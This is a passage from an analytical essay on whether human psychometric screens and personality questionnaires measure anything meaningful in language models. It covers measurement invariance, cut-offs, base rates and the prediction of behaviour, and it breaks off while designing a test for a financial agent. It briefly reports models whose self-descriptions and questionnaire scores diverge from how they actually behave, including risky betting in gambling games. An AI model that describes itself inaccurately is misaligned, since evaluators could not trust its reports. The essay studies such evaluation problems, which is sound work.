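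The order of the options may also have affected how the replies were scored. Many replies from the two GPT models hit the length limit before stating a decision, and the scoring program then took the last option mentioned. A reply that discusses the options in order and gets cut off will often end on a later option, and for these models option 4 was the riskiest. Without a goal prompt, the two GPT models appeared to choose the riskiest gamble 45% and 36% of the time, but in replies that stated a decision the rate was about 5%. Those replies may have come from easier decisions, so 5% may not be the true rate either. Lee and colleagues say only the direction of the GPT results on this measure is reliable. Claude's and Gemini's replies were complete, so this scoring problem can't explain why they went bankrupt more often with a goal.

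The published version of the slot-machine prompt that lets the agent choose its stake lists "Bet" first and "Stop playing" second, so a preference for the first option would look like persistence in gambling.

No one has measured how much order mattered in these games. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that on a balanced set of four-option questions, LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D 16%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C. More recent tests often find smaller effects. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten options in balanced order and found only a slight preference for the first. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a clear order effect in 20 of 90 comparisons, mostly with GPT-5-mini, which favoured the first option by 16 percentage points when it restated its view freely and the last by 23 points when it answered yes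 or no.

An effect that reverses with the question format can't be corrected using a figure from another study. Lee and colleagues played 50 games for each combination of model, prompt and betting rule, but repeating a game with the same menu only measures the same biased choice more precisely. Splitting those 50 games evenly between two menu orders would have shown how much the order mattered.

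## Measurement invariance between people and models

Because of response bias, a person and a model with the same level of a trait can get different scores. Bias is one of the ways a questionnaire can work differently in two groups, and Premise 5 requires that no such difference distort the comparison between people and models. This condition is called measurement invariance, and psychometricians often test for it when they translate a questionnaire or compare men with women.

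In their 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues apply a definition that William Meredith published in 1993. A set of answers *x* is invariant across groups if, for every group *g* and every level *θ* of the construct,

F(*x* | *θ*, *g*) = F(*x* | *θ*),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the answers. If an investigator already knows how anxious a respondent is, learning that the respondent is a chatbot should not change the prediction of its answers. The two groups can still differ in average anxiety.

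### Four levels of invariance

Nobody can observe *θ* directly, so researchers test invariance with a reflective factor model. For item *i*,

*xᵢ* = *τᵢ* + *λᵢθ* + *εᵢ*.

Here *τᵢ* is the intercept (the expected answer when *θ* is zero), *λᵢ* is the loading and *εᵢ* is the residual. Meyer and colleagues' response model is a special case in which every loading is +1 or −1 and bias shifts the intercepts.

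Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | How the answers are organised, but not scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average levels of the construct |
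| Strict | Also the residual variances | The shares of each group above a cut-off |

*Psychometric Characteristics of a New Scale for Measuring Self-efficacy*, a study of a gambling questionnaire, follows the usual procedure. The researchers first fit the same factor structure in both groups, then force the loadings, the intercepts and the residual variances to be equal, one set at a time. They accept each new constraint if the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is a perfect fit, drops by less than 0.01.

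The claim that ChatGPT is more anxious than the average patient therefore requires scalar invariance. Applying the human cut-off to ChatGPT requires something close to strict invariance, because random error can also push scores over the cut-off. Suppose two groups are equally anxious and everyone has an expected GAD-7 total of 8, but the error has a standard deviation of 1 point in one group and 4 in the other. If the errors are roughly normal, about 2% of the first group and 31% of the second will score 10 or more.

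### Equal anxiety, unequal totals

A difference in a single intercept can change a screening result. Suppose that in people every GAD-7 item has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1. A model has the same values on six items, but because it has no body, its intercept is −1 on the item about being too restless to sit still. The table gives the expected answers of a person and a model that both have an anxiety level of 1.5.

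| Respondent | Six other items | Restlessness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 9.0 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Model | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Only the person reaches the cut-off of 10. The model would need an anxiety level of 1.64 to match the person's total. If the model's answer about restlessness didn't depend on its anxiety at all, that item's loading would differ too, and the gap between the totals would widen as anxiety rose.

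Invariance tests can detect this kind of difference because one item doesn't fit the pattern of the other six. They are much worse at detecting a shift in every item. If an AI model answered all seven items half a point too high, its total would rise by 3.5 points, but the factor model would fit equally well with human intercepts and an anxiety level half a point higher. A screen with only forward-keyed items, such as the GAD-7, could therefore pass a test of scalar invariance even if response bias caused the entire difference between people and models.

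### The PGSI in different groups of people

The PGSI has done fairly well in invariance tests between groups of people. *Disordered gambling, or dependence and consequences* (James, Tillsley and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 British and Northern Irish surveys from 2007 to 2023, with 42,422 PGSI respondents, and compared results by survey, country within the UK, year, interview method and sampling frame. The loadings and intercepts were equal enough to pass in every comparison, but the residual variances were not. Average severity is therefore comparable between these groups, but comparisons of how many people score 8 or more are somewhat less secure.

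Miller, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *Validation of the problem gambling severity index using confirmatory factor analysis*, found that a one-factor model held across gender, age, income and type of gambler in more than 25,000 Canadians. They also looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with equally severe problems answer an item differently depending on their group. Only the item on borrowing showed a clinically significant difference, between people who played gambling machines or casino games and people who avoided them. Sharp et al. (2012) surveyed 3,000 adults in urban South Africa and found no differential item functioning due to translation.

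These comparisons were all within one country or between parts of the UK, so they are weak evidence about people in very different societies. The factor structure may also change with severity. James and colleagues list a study of more than 12,000 Canadians in which it was inconsistent across the PGSI's severity categories, and a small British study that found two factors among 49 problem gamblers.

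Whether a factor model seems to fit also depends on the estimation method. James and colleagues fitted the one-factor model to each survey in two ways and calculated the RMSEA, a measure of misfit for which researchers often set a limit of 0.06. It averaged 0.13 with a method that treats the answers as continuous and 0.01 with one designed for ordered categories. The usual limits are too lenient for the second method, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, a poor fit index alone would be weak evidence that a questionnaire fails in AI models, since the PGSI can produce one in people.

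### Early factor studies of language models

The best-known tests on language models are now mostly of historical interest because they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) first compared these models with 1,015,342 people on a 50-item personality questionnaire. They flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average of those flipped answers from the average for forward-keyed items. They call the difference agree bias, which equals 2*b* in the notation of Meyer and colleagues and should be near zero. It was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people.

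In a second experiment, each model answered the 60 items of the BFI-2, another personality questionnaire, as 100 different personas. The table shows Cronbach's alpha and the CFI for three factor models, calculated from answers given in one continuous conversation. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.95.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
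|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table (0.94) but some of the worst fit. Alpha can be interpreted as reliability only if the items reflect one factor, so with fit this poor, the 0.94 may not indicate high reliability.

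The fit indices are not decisive, because people also fell short of 0.95 on all three factor models, and GPT-4 matched them on the simplest one. The human figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire. One hundred questionnaires are also very few for a factor model with 60 items, and small samples make such models appear to fit worse. The three-facet figures for the two GPT models are unexpected, because a model with three correlated facets includes the one-factor model as a special case and should fit about as well or better. The large drop in fit suggests that the analysis forced the facets to be uncorrelated or that the software didn't find the best solution.

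In the experiment by Sühr and colleagues, adding a factor for the tendency to agree made the fit acceptable or nearly so in the human data, but the same analysis failed to reach a solution for any language model. The items also formed five clear groups in the human data, one for each trait, and no model reproduced this pattern under any prompt. The researchers did not run a formal multi-group test because there is no point in forcing the parameters to be equal when the factor model doesn't fit the language models' answers.

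In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared answers from 365 British adults with about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models. They didn't give the models personas, but varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One questionnaire measured six broad personality traits, and the other measured dark traits such as sadism.

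On the first questionnaire, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately well (CFI 0.75). The analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items the same way every time, so factor analysis was impossible. In an exploratory analysis, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, as one would expect if the answers depended more on the items' wording than on their content.

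In people, scores on the dark traits correlated negatively with scores for honesty and humility, between −0.33 and −0.57. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were positive, at about 0.41. The model also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which a developer who saw only the averages might have treated as a safety problem. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as in people, but weaker, between −0.22 and −0.24. Peereboom and colleagues point out that someone who looked only at total scores might have declared the questionnaires valid for GPT-4, even though its answers had no sensible factor structure.

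### What counts as a respondent

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ from one another. In the factor model, if the residuals are independent, two items have the covariance

Cov(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = *λᵢλⱼ* Var(*θ*).

In a group of people, Var(*θ*) is positive because some are more anxious than others. If a researcher runs one model 400 times and its anxiety is the same each time, Var(*θ*) is zero and the items don't covary, even if anxiety affects every answer. The analysis therefore can't detect a perfectly stable trait. If the model also gives the same answer to an item on every run, that item's correlations are undefined, because calculating them requires dividing by zero.

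The dark-trait answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shared too little variation for factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues took this to mean that no latent factor was present, but a fixed level of each trait would produce the same result. A fixed level would not produce the factor made up of reverse-keyed items, however, because those items could move together only if something varied between runs.

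Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual than a population, but argue that the correlations between honesty and the dark traits should have matched the theory even then. The theory, however, is about differences between people. Honest people tend to be less sadistic, but that doesn't mean one person becomes less sadistic whenever they become more honest, still less that random variation in a model's output will follow the same pattern. A fairer human comparison would be one person answering the questionnaire 400 times, and nobody would expect those answers to reproduce the six traits.

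Researchers can create variation in several ways, and the choice affects what a factor would describe.

| Respondents | What varies | What a factor would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | Random choices of words | Fluctuations around its usual answers |
| One model with reworded prompts | Instructions and format | Its sensitivity to prompts |
| One model with many personas | The assigned characters | How it portrays differences between people |
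| Many different models | Training and design | Differences between models |

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses repeated runs only to check whether a result is repeatable, and does not treat them as evidence of how stable human answers are. According to its checklist, invariance between the human and model data is not established.

A sample of different models is the closest counterpart to a sample of people, but a representative one is hard to assemble. Sühr and colleagues (2026) note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a small number of pre-trained ones. Treating them all as independent respondents would be like treating the members of a few large families as a national sample. Nobody has settled which models a representative sample should include, and new releases would soon make any such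 sample out of date. Invariance can also fail between models, for example if one developer has trained its model to deny having feelings and another has not.

### The case for valid personality scores

Greg Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave Google's PaLM models a 300-item personality questionnaire and a shorter one, and varied the prompts with short personas and differently worded instructions. They reported that some models' scores were reliable and valid under particular prompts, and that larger models trained to follow instructions produced the best results. Scores on the two questionnaires agreed, and when they prompted a model to show more or less of a trait, the difference also appeared in social media posts it wrote.

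Agreement between two questionnaires is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted, and the posts provide evidence beyond self-report. They also make it unlikely that the answers were noise.

Sühr and colleagues replied in 2023 that reliability figures such as alpha are meaningful only if the factor model fits, and that the language models they tested had acceptable reliability despite poor fit. They used the personas from the PaLM study but different models and a different questionnaire, so their results don't refute it. They suggest that PaLM may have been better at simulating human personalities, or that the PaLM study's longer questionnaire may have suited models better. Its length would also have raised alpha, because with 60 items per trait, an average correlation of only 0.1 between items gives an alpha of 0.87.

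Peereboom and colleagues object to relying on correlations between total scores because GPT-4's totals correlated in the expected direction without a sensible underlying structure. This shows that the method can mislead, but not that it misled Serapio-García's team, whose correlations came from different models and personas.

The personas limit what the PaLM results can show. If a prompt describes an outgoing person, a capable model will agree with statements about enjoying parties and write a cheerful post. The scores and posts then match because both follow the prompt. This is good evidence that a model can play an assigned character consistently. It doesn't show whether the model has a personality without the persona, or whether an extraversion score of 4 means the same thing for the model as for a person.

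### Recent tests of models playing people

Much of the newer research is about whether models can stand in for human participants. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), simulated respondents and real people answered a questionnaire with four subscales. The two groups' typical scores did not differ significantly on any subscale. But the configural model, which tests the least demanding level of invariance, did not fit acceptably (CFI 0.894, RMSEA 0.099), and fit worsened at each stricter level. Similar averages are therefore poor evidence that two groups' scores mean the same thing.

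Some newer models pass the configural test, which checks whether items cluster into the same groups for people and models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) applied it to personality items, comparing people with "digital twins", models that use information about particular people to answer as they would. When the models knew only people's demographic details, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b passed with every item included. DeepSeek V4-Flash passed after one reverse-keyed item was dropped, and Qwen 3.5 Plus passed after items including four reverse-keyed ones on agreeableness were dropped. Qwen failed when it was given people's results from experiments on heuristics and biases instead of their demographic details. Poor structure therefore isn't inevitable in language models, but configural invariance doesn't justify comparing their scores with people's.

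Models playing patients answer clinical questionnaires differently from real people. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 models played patients with a stated severity of illness. When their GAD-7 totals were between 12 and 19, the simulated patients reported having all seven symptoms at least some of the time in 99% to 100% of responses. Many real people with the same totals have no trouble with one or more of the symptoms. On a trauma questionnaire, people told to fake an injury denied having a symptom almost as often as injured people with the same total scores (a ratio of 0.90). For models playing injured students, the ratio was 0.37 or lower, so models in a patient's role differ even from people who are pretending. These results measure how well models imitate patients and don't show how a model would answer without the role.

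Research also gives some reason to doubt invariance when models are not simulating patients. Contreras cites a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which major models refused to answer standard human scales nearly 30% of the time, and scores differed by 5% to 20% between translations of the same item. The PGSI, by contrast, passed its translation test in South Africa. No published study appears to have tested the GAD-7 or the PGSI for invariance between people and models answering as themselves.

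### Failed invariance is not absence

A test of invariance may fail because the model lacks the trait, has a different trait, or has the same trait but responds to the questions differently. In their 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality, and they recommend developing new constructs for AI. In their 2023 paper, they called the use of human personality tests on the models of the time "futile". That criticism is fair when the scores are compared with human ones, but it doesn't settle whether the models have stable dispositions.

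A questionnaire item can work differently in a group without this meaning that the group lacks the condition. The PGSI's borrowing item, for example, works differently among casino players, who can still have gambling problems. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found an internal direction in Gemma that affects how much the model bets, whether or not a human questionnaire could measure that influence.

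Meredith's definition also assumes that every respondent has some level of the construct, because it compares respondents with equal levels of *θ*. If the anxiety scale does not apply to a chatbot, even at zero, the chatbot cannot be matched with a person. A researcher can still fit the factor model to its answers. A poor fit would be evidence against a shared trait, but a good fit would not establish one. Language models learn from text written by people, including many descriptions of which symptoms occur together, so a chatbot that had learned those patterns well enough could reproduce the human loadings and intercepts without being anxious.

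## Cut-offs, base rates and outside criteria

Even if a score meant the same thing in a person and a model, the human cut-off could be wrong for models. Premise 6 requires cut-offs and predictions to carry over. Researchers usually set a cut-off by comparing a screen's results with an outside standard, and how likely a positive result is to be correct depends on how common the disorder is in the group they test.

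### What a positive result is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disorder whom the screen flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the screen leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of the tested group that has the disorder. Together they determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the disorder:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

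Suppose a screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, and 10,000 people take it.

| Base rate | People with the disorder | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 270 | 78% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 150 | 97% |

A positive result is almost always right in a clinic where half the patients have the disorder, but it is wrong about three times out of four in a general survey with a base rate of 1%. Counting the positives in that survey would also give a prevalence of 3.9% instead of 1%.

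Gambino uses likelihood ratios for this kind of calculation in *Interpreting prevalence estimates of pathological gambling*. The odds that a flagged person has the disorder equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.03, or about 32, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 32 to 99, a probability of 24%.

Using many screens makes at least one false positive more likely. Khadangi and colleagues gave their chatbots 22 questionnaires. If a healthy person took 22 screens, each with a specificity of 97% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive would be 49%.

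### A clinical cut-off in population surveys

Researchers began using the SOGS in surveys before Lesieur and Blume had published it. In 1986 Rachel Volberg and her colleagues were preparing one of the first state-level surveys of problem gambling, in New York, and had few tools to choose from. Volberg (2022) recalls that Lesieur, a consultant to the project, gave them an advance copy. In 1989 Culleton objected that the screen produced too many false positives, and later reviewers agreed.

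The figures Gambino and Lesieur took from Stinchfield's 2002 study show that a cut-off can work very well in a clinic but mislead in a survey. A score of 5 or more identified 98.5% of the treated gamblers and only 1.7% of the gamblers from the general population. If half the people tested had the disorder, 98% of positive results would be correct, but at a base rate of 1%, only 37% would be.

These percentages are rough because the comparison is still between two extremes, and some of the about 14 people in the general sample who scored 5 or more may have had the disorder.

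A score right at the cut-off is also much weaker evidence than a high one. Only 0.9% of the treated gamblers scored exactly 5, compared with 0.4% of the general sample, a likelihood ratio of about 2. For scores of 5 or more, the ratio was 58. The ratio for exactly 5 is rough, because only about three people in each group had that score, but most treated gamblers scored well above the cut-off.

Follow-up interviews have often failed to confirm the survey results. *Best Practices in the Population Assessment of Problem Gambling* (Williams and Volberg, 2010) reviews several such studies. In New Zealand, interviewers confirmed 18 of the 65 people whom the SOGS had classed as pathological gamblers at some point in their lives, and 10 of the 26 it had classed as pathological gamblers in the past six months. They also found 11 current cases among 191 people below the six-month cut-off, so the false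 positives and false negatives partly cancelled out in the total. In Quebec, psychologists confirmed 22% of the problem gamblers identified by the SOGS and 12% of those identified by the PGSI.

A screen can rank people very accurately and still overcount cases. In *Psychometric Properties of the South Oaks Gambling Screen Revised for Adolescents*, a Chinese study, the screen had an area under the curve of 0.98, meaning that a random adolescent with gambling disorder would score higher than a random one without it about 98% of the time. But the chosen cut-off flagged 5.8% of the sample and only 0.8% met the DSM-5 criteria, so at most about one in seven of the flagged adolescents could have had the disorder.

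Gambino and Lesieur reject the complaint about false positives, partly because they see no agreed standard to judge it by. They add that asking about a recent period instead of a lifetime raises specificity but lowers sensitivity somewhat. That is a reasonable point, although Lesieur was defending his own screen.

They also argue that comparisons between groups matter more than overall rates. If the rate of problems is 4% in men and 2% in women by the SOGS, and 2% and 1% by DSM-IV, men are twice as likely to have a problem on either measure. But the ratio stays the same only if false positives rise and fall with true cases. With the screen in the worked example, true rates of 2% and 1% would be measured as 4.8% and 3.9%, and the ratio would shrink from 2 to about 1.2.

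Granero and colleagues offer a different defence, that a screen should flag too many people rather than too few because a clinical interview will later rule out the false positives. In their sample of older Spaniards, a cut-off of 4 had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 98.6%, and about 91% of the people who reached it had the disorder. That figure depends on the 47 patients recruited from a gambling clinic. If only 1% of the sample had the disorder, it would fall to 40%. The defence works well in a hospital, but not for a survey that publishes its count without interviewing anyone, or for a chatbot's score when no further assessment follows.

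### Where to draw the line on the PGSI

PGSI users disagree about what the same score means.

| PGSI score | Original category | Revision by Currie and colleagues | Cut-off advised by Williams and Volberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-problem | Non-problem | Below |
| 1–2 | Low risk | Low risk | Below |
| 3–4 | Moderate risk | Low risk | Below |
| 5–7 | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | Problem gambler |
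| 8–27 | Problem gambler | Problem gambler | Problem gambler |

Currie and colleagues tested the original categories on more than 25,000 Canadian gamblers. The median gambler in the problem category spent 7.1% of household income on gambling, compared with 1.5% in the moderate-risk, 0.8% in the low-risk and 0.2% in the non-problem category. The low-risk and moderate-risk groups were also alike in age, income, choice of games and mental health. Moving the boundary between them from 3 to 5 raised the moderate-risk group's median spending to 2.7% of income.

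The new categories were also somewhat more stable. Over 14 months, 20% of a separate sample changed category, compared with 30% under the old scoring, though the standard measure of agreement stayed at 0.63. Fewer people score near the new boundary, so fewer would cross it by chance. Currie's team proposed the boundary after seeing where the old categories overlapped, and they say it should be confirmed with other data.

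Williams and Volberg compared the PGSI with clinical judgement instead. A psychiatrist and a psychologist independently read 4,071 one-page profiles of people from an Ontario survey and an international online survey. Each profile listed the person's gambling, income, debts and answers to four gambling screens. About half of those who scored 3 or more on the PGSI were not problem gamblers in the clinicians' view, so counting everyone with that score would have overstated the number of problem gamblers by 85%. But Williams and Volberg thought the original threshold of 8 was "too stringent", and found that a cut-off of 5 was much more accurate.

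The two studies are compatible. People who score 8 or more can stand out from everyone else in their spending, as Currie's team found, even though many people with gambling problems score between 5 and 7.

The clinicians' judgements were not fully independent of the screens, because the profiles included the answers. The judgements also favoured a new screen that Williams had developed, which scored above 90% on sensitivity, specificity and PPV. That screen normally requires signs of both harm and impaired control to class someone as a problem gambler, and the definition given to the clinicians also required both.

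Base rates are also uncertain. Using a PGSI cut-off of 3, Williams and Volberg estimated that 4.1% of people were problem gamblers when interviewers met them in person and said the survey was about gambling. They estimated 0.8% in a telephone survey about health and recreation that left out anyone who had lost less than $300 in the past year.

The best cut-off also changes with the population and the purpose. Dellis, Sharp and colleagues (2014) compared the PGSI with a diagnostic interview in 127 South African gamblers, and their results favoured a slightly lower cut-off. *Enhancing the utility of the Problem Gambling Severity Index* analysed 5,881 people seeking help online in Australia and found that a score of 19 separated more severe from less severe problems. A cut-off of 8 would be little use there, because even the less severe group had a median score of 16.

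### What could stand in for a diagnosis

To test a human cut-off, researchers need people who have the disorder and people who don't. *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* combined eight datasets from Canada, the United States and Spain, covering 3,247 people. It used outpatients in gambling treatment as the group with the disorder and people from the community as the group without it. Lowering the diagnostic threshold from five criteria to four reduced the number of missed cases.

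Nobody has assembled a group of models with a diagnosed gambling disorder or anxiety disorder. Without one, researchers can't calculate a screen's sensitivity or specificity in models, or the base rate of the disorder. They therefore can't work out the positive predictive value (PPV), which could be 24%, 97% or meaningless, and they have no data for calibrating a human cut-off to models.

A clinician's interview with the model, like the one Anthropic's psychiatrist conducted, could serve as an outside criterion. Interviews work well for this in some human studies. In *The Berlin Inventory of Gambling behavior*, a screen based on the DSM-5 criteria agreed with experts' assessments after an interview in 98.6% of cases. But those experts knew from other patients what the disorder looks like, and no one has that experience with models. The interview would also give the clinician more text from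 the model, and that text can depend heavily on how the interviewer sets up the conversation.

Researchers could also create the groups themselves by training or instructing some models to gamble recklessly, then checking whether a screen identifies them. This would produce a sensitivity and a specificity, but for an artificial condition. If the researchers used only instructions, the test might show only that a model can stay in character.

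The most promising substitute is to check whether the score predicts what a model does in other tasks or in ordinary use. This is easier to check with models than with people, because researchers can log everything a model does. People's reports of their own gambling are unreliable. Williams and Volberg mention an American survey in which gamblers reported a net win of $3 billion at casinos over the past year, when the casinos had taken more than $20 billion from their customers.

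The predicted behaviour has to be separate from what the test measures. Bankruptcy in the slot-machine game is not a valid check on the Irrationality Index, because the index counts the large bets that cause bankruptcy. The other games that Lee and colleagues used are better checks. Gemma and LLaMA ranked in the same order on each indicator in all three games, which suggests that some betting habits carry over from one game to another. But a comparison of two models can't show how well a score predicts behaviour in general.

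### Prejudice questionnaires and prejudiced behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether questionnaire scores predict behavior in a larger set of models. They gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people and paired each questionnaire with a practical task.

| Questionnaire | Task | What counted as evidence of the trait |
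|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Gender-stereotyped wording |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Less prosperous areas for Black users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Advice that upholds the moral value in question |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Someone who looked only at these correlations might have thought the tests were working.

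But the scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with the tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. Within a model family, larger models often had lower racism scores but showed a wider gap between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and Black users. A company that used the questionnaire to choose the least biased model could have chosen one whose behaviour was among the most biased.

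The size of these relationships is uncertain. One model couldn't follow the task instructions, which left 16 for the comparison with behaviour. With 16 models, researchers can confidently distinguish a rank correlation from zero only if it is stronger than about 0.5 in either direction. The correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

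The sexism task has a further flaw that the housing task doesn't share. Jung and colleagues counted words from published lists, and their list of stereotypically feminine words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". So a letter about a woman will usually contain more "feminine" words than one about a man because of English grammar. This affects every model, but perhaps not equally, so it could change their ranking.

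Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. Questions about worry or gambling are less provocative, so the negative correlations might not appear with the GAD-7 or the PGSI. But a model trained to deny having feelings could give a misleadingly low anxiety score for a similar reason.

### A questionnaire written for models

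Another possible reason the questionnaires failed to predict behaviour is that their questions were written for humans. Contreras tested this in June 2026 with the questionnaire about language models' own habits. The 25 models' answers formed five traits, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. The models then produced 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Human raters judged 300 of the replies. Three AI models judged the full set, but each skipped replies from its own developer's models.

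The table shows how strongly the three sources agreed about which models had more of each trait.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
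| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges often agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions matched that behavior poorly. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain the low correlations between self-descriptions and ratings, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

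Verbosity was the partial exception, since people tended to see disclaimers, preambles and extra offers of help in the models that said they added them. But the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The results for other single traits are also imprecise, although the average across all five is unlikely to exceed 0.18.

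The results for responsiveness are a reason to be cautious about replacing a clinician with an AI judge. The models' self-descriptions agreed much more with the AI judges than with people, even after Contreras adjusted for the length and formatting of the replies. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it worked well for this trait. The difference in agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it was one of several comparisons, so it needs replication.

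Because Contreras wrote the questions for language models, human vocabulary can't fully explain the gap. Models may also answer rating scales differently from ordinary requests. That would be just as serious a problem for a screen, which is meant to indicate how the respondent lives or behaves outside the questionnaire.

Neither study used a clinical screen, and no published study appears to have tested whether a model's GAD-7 or PGSI score predicts its later behaviour. These scores might predict something that the other questionnaires didn't, but anyone who relies on them needs to show that they do.

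### Human bands as a descriptive scale

Khadangi and colleagues could reply that they don't need an outside criterion, because they use human thresholds only to locate a model's answers on a familiar scale. This is a good defence of reporting the number, because a total of 12 out of 21 accurately summarises seven answers whether a person or a model gave them.

This argument is a weaker defence of the label, because a clinician can learn something from "moderate" about how a patient is coping, but for a chatbot it means only that the total score was between 10 and 14.

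The PGSI categories describe a respondent's gambling as well as their total score. A summary by the charity GambleAware describes problem gamblers as "gambling with negative consequences and a possible lack of control". A chatbot that answered "sometimes" to every question would fall into that category without ever having placed a bet. Williams and Volberg recommend asking the questions only of people who gamble at least once a month, which would exclude the chatbot.

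Even specialists don't always keep to the original meaning of the categories. Many researchers count everyone with a PGSI score of 3 or more as a problem gambler, although Ferris and Wynne called scores of 3 to 7 "moderate risk". Currie's team warn that "problem gamblers" is an inaccurate name for such a mixed group. Researchers often have practical reasons for combining the groups. In *Longitudinal associations between adverse childhood experiences and moderate-risk to problem gambling*, a British study, only 7 participants scored 8 or more at age 17, and only 30 did at 24. That study combined the groups but named both categories in its results.

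The same label can also cover different scores. *The Gambling Consumption Mediation Model (GCMM)*, a study of Icelandic surveys, used the revised categories, so its "low-risk" group includes people whom other studies would call moderate-risk. Currie and colleagues suggest that many users may not know about the problems with the PGSI's scoring. In their survey of 142 gambling professionals, 38% were neutral on whether false positives were a concern with the PGSI.

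Readers of AI research are even less likely to know what a severity band was originally for. The headlines about "real gambling addiction" are only indirect evidence of how people would understand "moderate anxiety" in a chatbot, and there appears to be no published survey on the question.

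## What the criticisms imply for behavioural evaluations of AI

A company that plans to let an AI agent handle money needs to know what the agent will do with the money, and under what conditions. It does not have to settle whether the agent has anything like a gambling disorder. The faults of the gambling screens and the slot-machine index suggest how to design a test that would predict how the agent behaves under those conditions.

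*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "reckless". The systematized concept is one explicit definition that connects the word to things an observer could record. The instruments are the tasks and scoring rules, and the measurements are the resulting numbers. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. The Irrationality Index, for example, had a formula but no definition that could settle whether a $50 bet toward a $200 target was irrational.

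### A test for a financial agent

Suppose a small charity wants an agent to look after a $10,000 reserve. Each simulated quarter, the agent pays invoices, answers emails and divides the reserve among three options.

| Option | Return in a quarter | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account | +1%, guaranteed | +1% |
| Fund A | +12% or −6%, equally likely | +3% |
| Fund B | +30% or −30%, equally likely | 0% |

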